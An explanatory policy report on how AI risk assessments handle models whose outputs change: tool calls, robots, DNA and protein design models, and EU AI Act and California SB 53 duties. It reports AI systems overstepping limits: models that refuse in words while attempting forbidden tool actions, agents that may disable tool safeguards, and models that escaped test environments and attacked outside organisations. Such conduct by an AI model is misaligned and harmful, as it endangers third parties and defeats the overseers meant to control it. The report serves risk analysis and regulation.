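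A low rate of unsafe calls doesn't necessarily mean a model has good judgement either. Command R looked safer than the other models because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, because the wording changed along with the output. Only the tool versions mentioned tools and specified which ones to use. Part of the gap might also come from models refusing a chat request once and answering it the next time. These open models are much less capable than the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sold in 2026. However, Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar gap in six leading commercial and open models, all of which sometimes refused in words while attempting the forbidden action.

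Gupta and colleagues also calculated each model's refusal direction from the chat requests. The refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level removed between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma. But the models mostly stopped calling tools rather than calling them safely. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also stopped many harmless ones or garbled the output.

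Compared with neutral instructions, written safety reminders cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. So a developer who connects a chatbot to tools can't rely on its refusal scores from chat. Testing tool calls is often simpler than grading prose, because a program can check, for example, whether a transfer had the required approval.

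### Robots

Some robot models output short series of numbers that a controller converts into motion. The argument about tool calls applies here too, because the numbers cause no movement until someone connects a machine.

The safeguards for computer use work less well for robots. A person can approve a purchase before it happens, but not each of the many small commands that move a robot's arm every second, and no one can undo an injury. Much of the protection has to come from the machine and its surroundings, such as limits on speed and force, or sensors that stop the arm when someone comes close. A movement that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife, so testers need to know what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

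General-purpose models are becoming more useful for this work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" by models that the company sells mainly for tasks such as coding and research. If a customer connects one of these models to a robot, the model may keep writing commands as before, and its developer might not know that those commands now move a machine.

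## Biological sequences: models that output DNA and proteins

Some AI models output biological sequences instead of words or pictures. A DNA sequence is written with four letters, A, C, G and T, each representing one chemical unit of the molecule. A protein sequence uses about twenty letters, one for each kind of amino acid. Many of these models work much like a text model, predicting each letter from the ones before it, but they learn from the DNA or proteins of living things instead of web pages.

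A sequence has no physical effect while it is on a computer. To find out what it does, someone has to make the molecule and usually put it into a living cell. Reading the sequence first gives little warning of what will happen. The expert who reviewed OpenAI's biology diagrams could judge them by looking, but even specialists can't do this with a genome, an organism's complete set of DNA. In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the chemical engineer Brian Hie says it is extraordinarily difficult to make sense of a 5,400-letter string gene by gene.

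Software can compare a new sequence with known ones, but *From prompts to genomes* points out that a sequence can look natural and still fail to work, and that similarity becomes weaker evidence as designs move further from anything in nature. A laboratory test would settle what a sequence does, but testing a dangerous one would mean making it. Safety evaluators therefore have to rely mostly on indirect measures.

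### What Evo 2 generates

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed with NVIDIA and several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2's training data contained 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, including more than 128,000 whole genomes. Researchers can use the model to analyse existing DNA. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at predicting which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease.

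Evo 2 can also write DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a natural sequence and let it continue. It produced sequences resembling the genome of a small bacterium, a yeast chromosome and the DNA of human mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Nearly 70% of the genes that software found in the bacterial sequences resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the previous model, Evo 1.

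Those percentages measure resemblance and don't show whether the genomes would function. McCarty notes in *AI-Designed Phages* that nobody had built these genomes in a laboratory. The version of the research published in Nature, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), does report experimental validation, but for a narrower task. Researchers used Evo 2 with other models to design stretches of DNA that are more or less accessible to the cell's machinery.

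### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers released Evo 2 openly, including its weights, code and training data. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove an output filter, so they put their main safeguard in the training data. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

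Brixi and colleagues tested the exclusion and found that Evo 2 predicted the letters of the excluded genomes poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When red teamers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. The exclusion is stronger protection than a refusal, because Janus-Pro could still draw what it had learned to refuse, whereas Evo 2 seemed to lack the relevant ability.

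However, the researchers warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Later work, summarised in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), found that additional training restored some of the missing ability on computer-based prediction tests. An assessment of the released model may therefore not hold for a modified copy, although these tests do not show that the modified copy could design a working virus. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) says that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences", which is too strong a claim for a model that anyone can retrain.

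Hie defends open release by arguing that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that developers can build safety checks into AI, which is impossible with natural evolution. His first argument is about marginal risk. It is reasonable when applied to people who would be content with a known pathogen, but less convincing for a capable group that wants something worse than nature offers. His second argument depends on the safety checks surviving modification.

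*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of an international report on AI safety, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. Many such tools may not need them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning of high concern.

### Phage genomes that worked

In September 2025 Hie, Samuel King and their colleagues reported the first working genomes designed by AI. They used Evo models to design variants of ΦX174, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and whose genome has only 5,386 letters and 11 genes. The models generated thousands of candidates; *AI Generates Viral Genomes* puts the number at 11,000. The team selected 302, managed to synthesise 285 and tested those on a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Sixteen of the 285 worked (5.6%).

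Each of the 16 new phages had between 67 and 392 mutations compared with its nearest natural relative, and 13 contained mutations found in no known natural sequence. A few outperformed natural ΦX174 in laboratory tests. Mixtures of the new phages also overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli* that ΦX174 alone could not kill. Overcoming such resistance is the main medical reason for doing the work.

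Hie told Stanford that the model wrote each genome in a single pass and that "we didn't add anything". That is true of the writing step, but people did a lot before and after it. According to Arc Institute, the team gave the models extra training on related phages, chose the prompts and wrote new gene-finding software because standard programs missed at least four of the 11 genes. The researchers also required each design to keep a protein similar to the one that determines which bacteria ΦX174 infects. This control worked, as the new phages grew in the intended strain and one close relative but in none of six other strains.

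Evolution also helped some of the phages work. The phage researcher Simon Jackson points out that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published when the study appeared in Science in August 2026. The success rate for genomes exactly as the models wrote them may therefore be lower than 5.6%.

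In the same collection, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo considers genome models less risky than text models, because someone has to test each design in a laboratory and few succeed. This describes the present obstacle well, but a low success rate hinders an amateur much more than a well-equipped laboratory, which can test hundreds of designs, as this team did. His argument therefore supports a lower risk rating more strongly for novices than for states.

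The result shows that a sequence model's output can be a working biological design, so assessors can no longer dismiss such output as text that merely resembles DNA. It doesn't show that Evo could do the same for a virus that infects people. ΦX174 is among the simplest and best-studied viruses, and the models were trained on more than two million phage genomes, while their developers deliberately left out human viruses.

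### Written advice and designed sequences

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) between lowering the barriers to existing capabilities and raising the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a skilled group could do. A chatbot's written advice on biology mainly lowers barriers, while a tool that designs biological sequences is more likely to raise the ceiling.

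| | Written advice | Designed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains most | People who lack knowledge | People with training and a laboratory |
| What it could add | Easier use of known methods | Properties that are hard to find by other means |
| What people still need | Materials, practical skill and the judgement to spot bad advice | Materials, practical skill, computing skill and a way to select and test designs |
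| Where the developer can intervene | Refusals, monitoring and account suspensions | Training data and access to the model |
| Where others can intervene | Controls on materials, including DNA orders | Controls on materials, including DNA orders |

The size of either effect is uncertain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* summarises the report's view that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions and help to fix failed experiments, but that practical barriers make the added real-world risk hard to estimate. Someone using a model's sequence faces the same barriers without instructions, so a sequence may be less useful to a novice than laboratory instructions.

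The distinction weakens when a text model operates the biological tool. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment which found that AI agents could already do the first steps of choosing and running such tools. The user then needs less computing skill, although the laboratory work remains. The Forum also warns that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into a tool. Neither a test of the text model's written answers nor a test of the sequence model that assumes an expert user would cover this combination.

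Most people who want a designed sequence must order the DNA from a company that makes it. The company can screen the order by checking it against sequences of concern and, ideally, checking the customer. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, describe this screening as a safeguard close to a "material choke point". Unlike safeguards in the model, screening works whether the sequence came from Evo 2, a modified copy of that model or a textbook.

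Suppliers that screen for similarity to known threats may miss a new sequence with the same function, and AI design makes this weakness worse. Trump and colleagues cite research showing that AI-designed proteins could strain screening software, and that developers could strengthen the software given early warning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded tools detect some AI-reformulated sequences. Customer checks are a useful second layer because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

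Trump and colleagues want developers to hold back a model with a worrying biological capability until outside experts have evaluated it and defenders have had time to prepare, for example by updating screening tools. The delay would depend on a capability found in testing, not on the model's name or type. This suits sequence models well, since two models with the same output type can differ greatly in how well they handle viral sequences. A delay would do little about an open model already in circulation.

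### Biological models and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks only if their model is general-purpose and has systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because a biological model could be dangerous without counting as general-purpose. Its example is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest.

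To show that ESM3 poses a relevant risk, the researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model might make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and not based on any measurements. They base the analysis on the small open version because anyone can run it, but according to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers removed viral sequences and other agents of concern from that version's training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that excluding viral proteins noticeably weakened ESM3 on virus-related tests. The seven-step analysis gives a reason to require an assessment of such models, but it doesn't establish that the open version of ESM3 is dangerous.

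Qureshi and colleagues make a stronger case that ESM3 probably falls outside the category of general-purpose models. The criteria in the European Commission's guidelines are a large amount of training computation and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues also say it takes no human language as input, although they describe users prompting it with keywords. This inconsistency makes little difference, because a model that turns a few keywords into a protein still doesn't generate language.

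The Act itself is less clear than the guidelines, which are not binding. One of its explanatory recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained in a certain way on a large amount of data, should count as general. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and does several jobs, including designing proteins and predicting their shapes, but all of them concern proteins. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough.

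Qureshi and colleagues overstate the computation used to train the smallest version of ESM3. They put it at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10²³, but Brixi and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which is the open one, is one-seventieth of that size, so even with the same training data it would have needed only about 1.5 × 10²² operations. It would therefore still fall short of the guidelines' threshold if the Commission dropped the language requirement, as Qureshi and colleagues suggest. Evo 2 would be a better example, since it is open and its largest version used 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations.

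Qureshi and colleagues also argue that the Act's drafters had biological models in mind, since Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider when judging systemic risk. But the annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, so the drafters may have been thinking of a chatbot that learns to output DNA, not a specialist model that outputs nothing else. The wording shows that they considered sequences relevant to risk, but not which models they meant to cover.

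Of the four remedies in the paper, the quickest is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 by decision. The others are to revise the guidelines, amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, and use other laws, such as export controls. Amending the Act would be slow, but it would avoid having to call a protein model general-purpose, which the first two remedies require.

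The main reply is that narrow models belong under other rules. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that lawmakers can legitimately limit these duties to certain models for practical reasons, as long as nobody assumes the other models are safe. This reply has practical merit because biologists could write more precise tests for a DNA model than a general AI law can, and such a model doesn't pose many of the harms that regulators look for in a chatbot, such as manipulating its users.

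Bloomfield and colleagues propose an alternative: controlling data instead of models. They would sort biological data into five levels and restrict access only to the small amount of newly created data that could give models dangerous abilities. This could reduce concern about open models, because anyone who wanted to retrain one would have more trouble getting that data. The approach can't withdraw data that is already public, and the researchers say their levels still need experimental testing.

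The reply is weak for now because the other rules are incomplete. The proposed European Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products of concern, according to the legislative tracker BILL. EESC (2026), an opinion from the EU's advisory European Economic and Social Committee, supports controls on a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences, and recommends licensing their recipients. But the act was still a proposal in April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Screening would also control what people can order, without requiring developers to test a sequence model before release.

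Under the Commission's current guidelines, a company that added DNA output to a leading chatbot would already have duties to assess severe risks, because the chatbot generates language. A laboratory that released the same ability as a separate model would probably have no such duties under them. If a user connected that model to the chatbot, the chatbot's developer would be responsible for assessing what its model could do with such tools, though the laboratory might know more about what the sequences could do.

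## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's output type helps determine whether it counts as general-purpose and whether the European Commission may class it as having systemic risk. It also determines which outputs a company must mark as AI-generated. But the Act has no rule requiring a company to repeat its risk assessment whenever a model gains a new output type. The nearest equivalent is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how companies with the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act.

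Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

### Which outputs make a model general-purpose

A company can't easily check its model against the Act's definition, which refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler test. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Language includes speech and writing, including computer code. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

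Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ operations. The draft guidelines of April 2025 set the figure at 10²², according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. They named text and images as the relevant outputs, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10²³ after deciding that its smallest example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

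The Commission chose the output types based on the range of tasks they allow. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other output type gives a model such wide abilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission included them because they can produce many kinds of visual content. Because these criteria concern usefulness, the list is a poor guide to which outputs are dangerous.

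A listed output type isn't enough if the model does only one job. The Commission gives these examples, all trained with 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Does it meet the simple test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcription | Yes, it generates text | No, if it does nothing else |
| Text read aloud | Yes, it generates speech | No, if it does nothing else |
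| Image sharpening or repair | Yes, it generates images | No, if it does nothing else |
| Songs from written prompts | Yes, the lyrics count as speech | No, if it does nothing else |
| Chess or weather | No | No, if it does nothing else |

The entry for image sharpening is odd, because the test refers to images generated from text and a sharpening model starts from a picture. The mistake has no effect, since the Commission excludes the model anyway. The exception also works in the other direction, so a model that fails the simple test can still be general-purpose if it does a wide enough range of tasks. It is unclear whether a protein-design model could qualify this way.

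A new output type can therefore bring a narrow model under the rules for general-purpose models, for example if a model that reads text aloud gains the ability to hold conversations. A chatbot is normally general-purpose already, so adding image generation doesn't change its category.

### Systemic risk and documentation

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever its output type. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

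The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, number of users and access to tools. Another criterion covers input and output types, such as text to image or biological sequences, and refers to separate capability thresholds for each type. Separate thresholds would make sense because an image model could be among the most advanced of its kind with far less training than a leading text model. However, when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it still applied the same threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to every type.

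Annex XIII lists factors for the Commission to consider, but it doesn't require a provider to do anything when a model's output type changes. A provider could have such a duty if the Commission had accepted its argument that the model should not be in the systemic-risk category. The provider must then notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind that decision changes substantially. The Commission strongly advises providers making this argument to describe the model's input and output types and expected use of tools. A company that had relied on its model producing only text would probably have to notify the Commission again before adding images.

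Providers must also include input and output types in the technical documentation they give to companies building on a model, and must keep that documentation up to date, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, but only if their developers publish similar information for everyone. The documentation gives regulators a record to check, but a provider can add images to the listed output types without testing the images the model produces.

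### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026; iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

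The law firm William Fry points out that the duty covers any AI system that generates such content, even if the underlying model isn't general-purpose. The European Commission excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

A provider that adds images to a chatbot needs a new way to mark them, because a watermark hidden in the choice of words can't be used in a picture. Providers must now mark text too. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

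DLA Piper (2026) divides Article 50 into four duties, two for providers and two for deployers (the organisations that use AI systems). Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed the text, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report without a label if an editor has checked it, but it must label a deepfake video even if an editor has approved it.

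Actions are not on Article 50's list of outputs to mark, but another part of the article covers them by requiring systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Under the Commission's guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. An agent that telephones a restaurant would have to disclose both. These disclosures help the person who answers, but they don't reduce the risk that an agent will take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong files.

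### A ban that applies to pictures and sound

The Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes matters more in practice once a text model can produce images. The wording Jarovsky quotes covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A written sexual story about the same person appears to fall outside the ban.

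If a general chatbot lacks adequate safeguards, its provider breaks the rule when users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures without making significant technical changes. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A provider can't know whether its safeguards are adequate without testing them on images. The ban therefore comes close to requiring a new assessment when a chatbot starts generating images. But it covers only sexual content, so it wouldn't lead a provider to check whether the same model draws accurate diagrams for making a toxin.

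### When the Code requires another assessment

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the assessment of a wider range of risks. It applies to signatories whose models have systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the European Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information.

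Besides full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life under Measure 1.2. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation used to answer requests, or affordances. Each company chooses its own points and has to justify them. It can use automated tests that don't meet the standards for a full assessment, but it should investigate further if the results are worrying.

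In a full assessment, the company identifies the severe risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It must do this before first putting the model on the market, and explain its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update that report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Examples of such grounds are a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and a material change in the model's capabilities, affordances or propensities (tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive).

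Samwald and colleagues don't name a new output type as an example in either measure, but they do name the usual ways of adding one. A company that trains a single network to generate images will probably do so through "further post-training", and a company that connects a chatbot to a separate image generator gives it an additional tool. Both methods are among the Code's examples of how a model's capabilities or affordances can change. Either company would therefore have trouble arguing that the Code doesn't cover the change, but it could still argue that the change isn't material.

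If a deliberate change is material enough to require an update, the company must finish the assessment before release. This protects people who might otherwise be harmed before the assessment was finished. For other changes, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with a few exceptions. This could expose an output change that the company had wrongly considered minor. But six months is slow compared with the abuse of Grok on X, which spread within days.

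A provider could also settle in advance whether adding image output calls for an updated Model Report. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for safety would no longer hold. If the provider listed "the model generates images", adding image output would be a clear reason to update the report, without any amendment to the Code.

### What the new assessment has to cover

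Once a full assessment is under way, Measure 3.2 of the Code requires tests "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". A provider that thinks a model's diagrams could help someone make a biological weapon must therefore test the diagrams as well as the written answers.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk for companies to consider. These include model capabilities such as processing several modalities, using tools (including computer use) and controlling physical systems. They also include the model's setting, such as its access to other AI models, how the company distributes it and how many people use it. "Processing" could mean taking in images or producing them, and the Code doesn't distinguish between the two.

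Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list omits voice-cloning fraud and sexual images of real people. The Code mentions intimate images and child sexual abuse material as examples to consider in a broader search for risks, but a company needs to treat them as systemic only if the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Much weaker image generators can make such pictures, so a company could argue that the risk isn't systemic. The Digital Services Act and the ban on sexual deepfakes are better suited to that harm.

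### Treating a changed model as similarly safe

A provider can skip some of the work, such as independent outside tests of the risk in question, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must usually have passed a full assessment, but a model on the market before the Code was published can also qualify if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason for concern.

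Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions, which the provider checks separately for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, affordances or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

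A text model that gains the ability to produce images could meet all three conditions for the risk of cyberattacks. The provider would have more trouble meeting them for the risk of biological weapons, because illustrated laboratory instructions could be a materially different route to harm.

The benchmark condition gives weak protection when a model gains the ability to produce images. The model's score on written questions may stay the same, and a test that requires answers as images can understate its knowledge. A provider could therefore meet this condition without learning whether the images help anyone cause harm. The other two conditions are more likely to prevent a mistaken exemption because they require the provider to consider what has changed.

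### Adding image output with 1% more training

Suppose a company trains a text model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. It then trains the model further to generate images, which takes another 1%, or 5 × 10²³ operations.

If the original provider does this training, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, so the provider's duty to assess systemic risk continues. A provider that has signed the Code must decide whether the change is material and, if it is, complete a full assessment before release. The 1% figure doesn't exempt the provider, but training on that scale may not trigger even a lighter test if the provider has defined its trigger points only by large increases in training computation.

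Now suppose another company obtains the model's weights and does the same training. The Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation:

one-third threshold = 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

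The second company used only about 3% of that amount. It would normally have no duty to assess the model's systemic risks, even though it made the same change.

| Duty | Original provider adds images | Another company adds images |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | Yes, throughout the model's life | Normally no |
| Complete a full assessment before release | Yes under the Code, if the change is material | Normally no |
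| Update the model's documentation | Yes | Normally no |
| Mark the images as AI-generated | Yes, if it provides the system | Yes, if it provides the system |
| Guard against sexual deepfakes | Yes, if it provides the system | Yes, if it provides the system |

The calculation does not settle the second company's position, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. Someone could reasonably argue that adding image output is a significant change in capability at any amount of computation. The European Commission is stricter in its published answers, where it says that a modifier becomes a provider "specifically" when it exceeds one-third. Neither document is binding, so a court could take the broader view.

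If the second company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model used, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company in this example would still be below it. But if the original model had used more than 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, adding 1% would exceed the replacement threshold, so the same modification could make a company a provider only because it lacked information. If the company trained the model through the original provider's online service, without controlling the weights, the Commission might treat the original provider as the modifier.

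Building image generation into an existing network could bring fewer duties than building a separate generator. If the second company used its 5 × 10²³ operations to train a separate image generator from scratch, that generator would meet the Commission's simple test for a general-purpose model. The company would then have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, although it still wouldn't have the duties for systemic risk.

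The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. The provider may be unable to foresee the effects of some smaller ones too. BAGEL gave far more unsafe answers in text than the Qwen model it was built from, so a modified model can behave very differently even in its original output type. The original provider should consider how others might retrain its model and should monitor what happens after release, but if it has published the weights, it may never learn of a modification.

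Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission applies that date to a model's whole lifecycle, which includes later development by the same provider. If the provider added image output to such a model in 2026, the model would therefore appear to keep the August 2027 deadline, except for the marking duty and the ban on sexual deepfakes.

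### Naming output changes in the Code

The Code's general test has the advantage of covering changes that don't affect the output type. For example, it would cover the command line that OpenAI gave Operator's successor, because the Code mentions access to additional tools.

A general test also avoids arguments about whether a mouse click or a connected image generator counts as a new output type or as a tool. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is easier with a broad test than with a list of media. They add that signatories needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate. If every output change required a full assessment, a company might spend weeks testing whether adding speech to a model had made it better at hacking.

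The company that wants to launch the product is the first to judge whether a change is "material". If it decides that the change is immaterial, it doesn't have to update its report before release, so the AI Office may not see its reasoning. A new output type is much easier to verify than a rise in capabilities, which only the developer may know about. Anyone who uses a chatbot can see that it has started to produce images.

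OpenAI's experience with images gives some support for naming a change of output type as a trigger for a new assessment. The company ran no new tests for severe risks on GPT-4o's images, but the expert review of Images 2.0 a year later found some pictures that might help a novice with biological weapons. This shows that a company can't safely judge such risks from the output type alone, though it doesn't prove that a test in 2025 would have found the same problem, because Images 2.0 was a better model.

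Measure 1.2 is probably the best place to name output changes, among the trigger points for lighter tests. A company adding images could give the model matched requests for text and pictures, and have an expert review a sample of the results. If the expert found little difference, the company could keep its existing assessment. If the difference was larger, Measure 7.6 would already require a full assessment before release. This would take much less work than a full assessment for every new output type, and would give the company evidence for its judgement. The wider test would still have to cover new tools, users and forms of distribution.

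### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its first known use of these powers concerns actions taken by AI models rather than synthetic media. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

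By 6 December the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission had not announced a fine in either case, and its requests concerned the break-ins, not a failure to reassess a model after its output type changed.

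It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about its reach. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers must assess systemic risk from then on. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

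Whether the research exemption applies matters more for actions than for most other outputs, because testing an AI system's actions can itself harm people outside the test. If the exemption applies, the duty to assess that risk may begin only after the most dangerous tests are over.

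## California's SB 53 and the developers' own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to publish which types of output each model supports. They must publish a new report only if a model is new or "substantially modified", and the law leaves it to the largest developers to explain what they count as a substantial modification. The law doesn't list a new output type as a reason to assess a model again.

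### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the law, a company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it has extra duties if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

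The threshold excludes some models with unusual outputs, such as the DNA model Evo 2, whose largest version used about one forty-fourth of the computation needed to meet it. It also excludes a text model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the EU would presume to have systemic risk, so the developer could add images without any duty under SB 53.

Developers must count later training as well as the original run toward SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a company had trained a text model with 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations and used 1% more to teach it to speak, the total would be just over 10²⁶. SB 53 would then cover the model, but only because it was already so close to the threshold.

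A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card.

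The list of output types may include little information about a model's actions. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists text and diagrams as outputs. The list doesn't include clicks or tool calls, although the same page reports that the model refused 79.5% of harmful computer-use tasks. If a company's SB 53 reports followed the same practice, the list wouldn't change when the company connected a model to a browser.

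### What counts as a substantial modification

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish a framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the public may never learn how they decide.

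The gap could last. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", starting by January 2027.

A new output type doesn't necessarily count as a substantial modification just because it would make the developer's existing report out of date. Supported languages are on the same list as output types, so adding Welsh would also make the report out of date, but few people would say that it substantially modifies the model.

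### A covered model that gains speech

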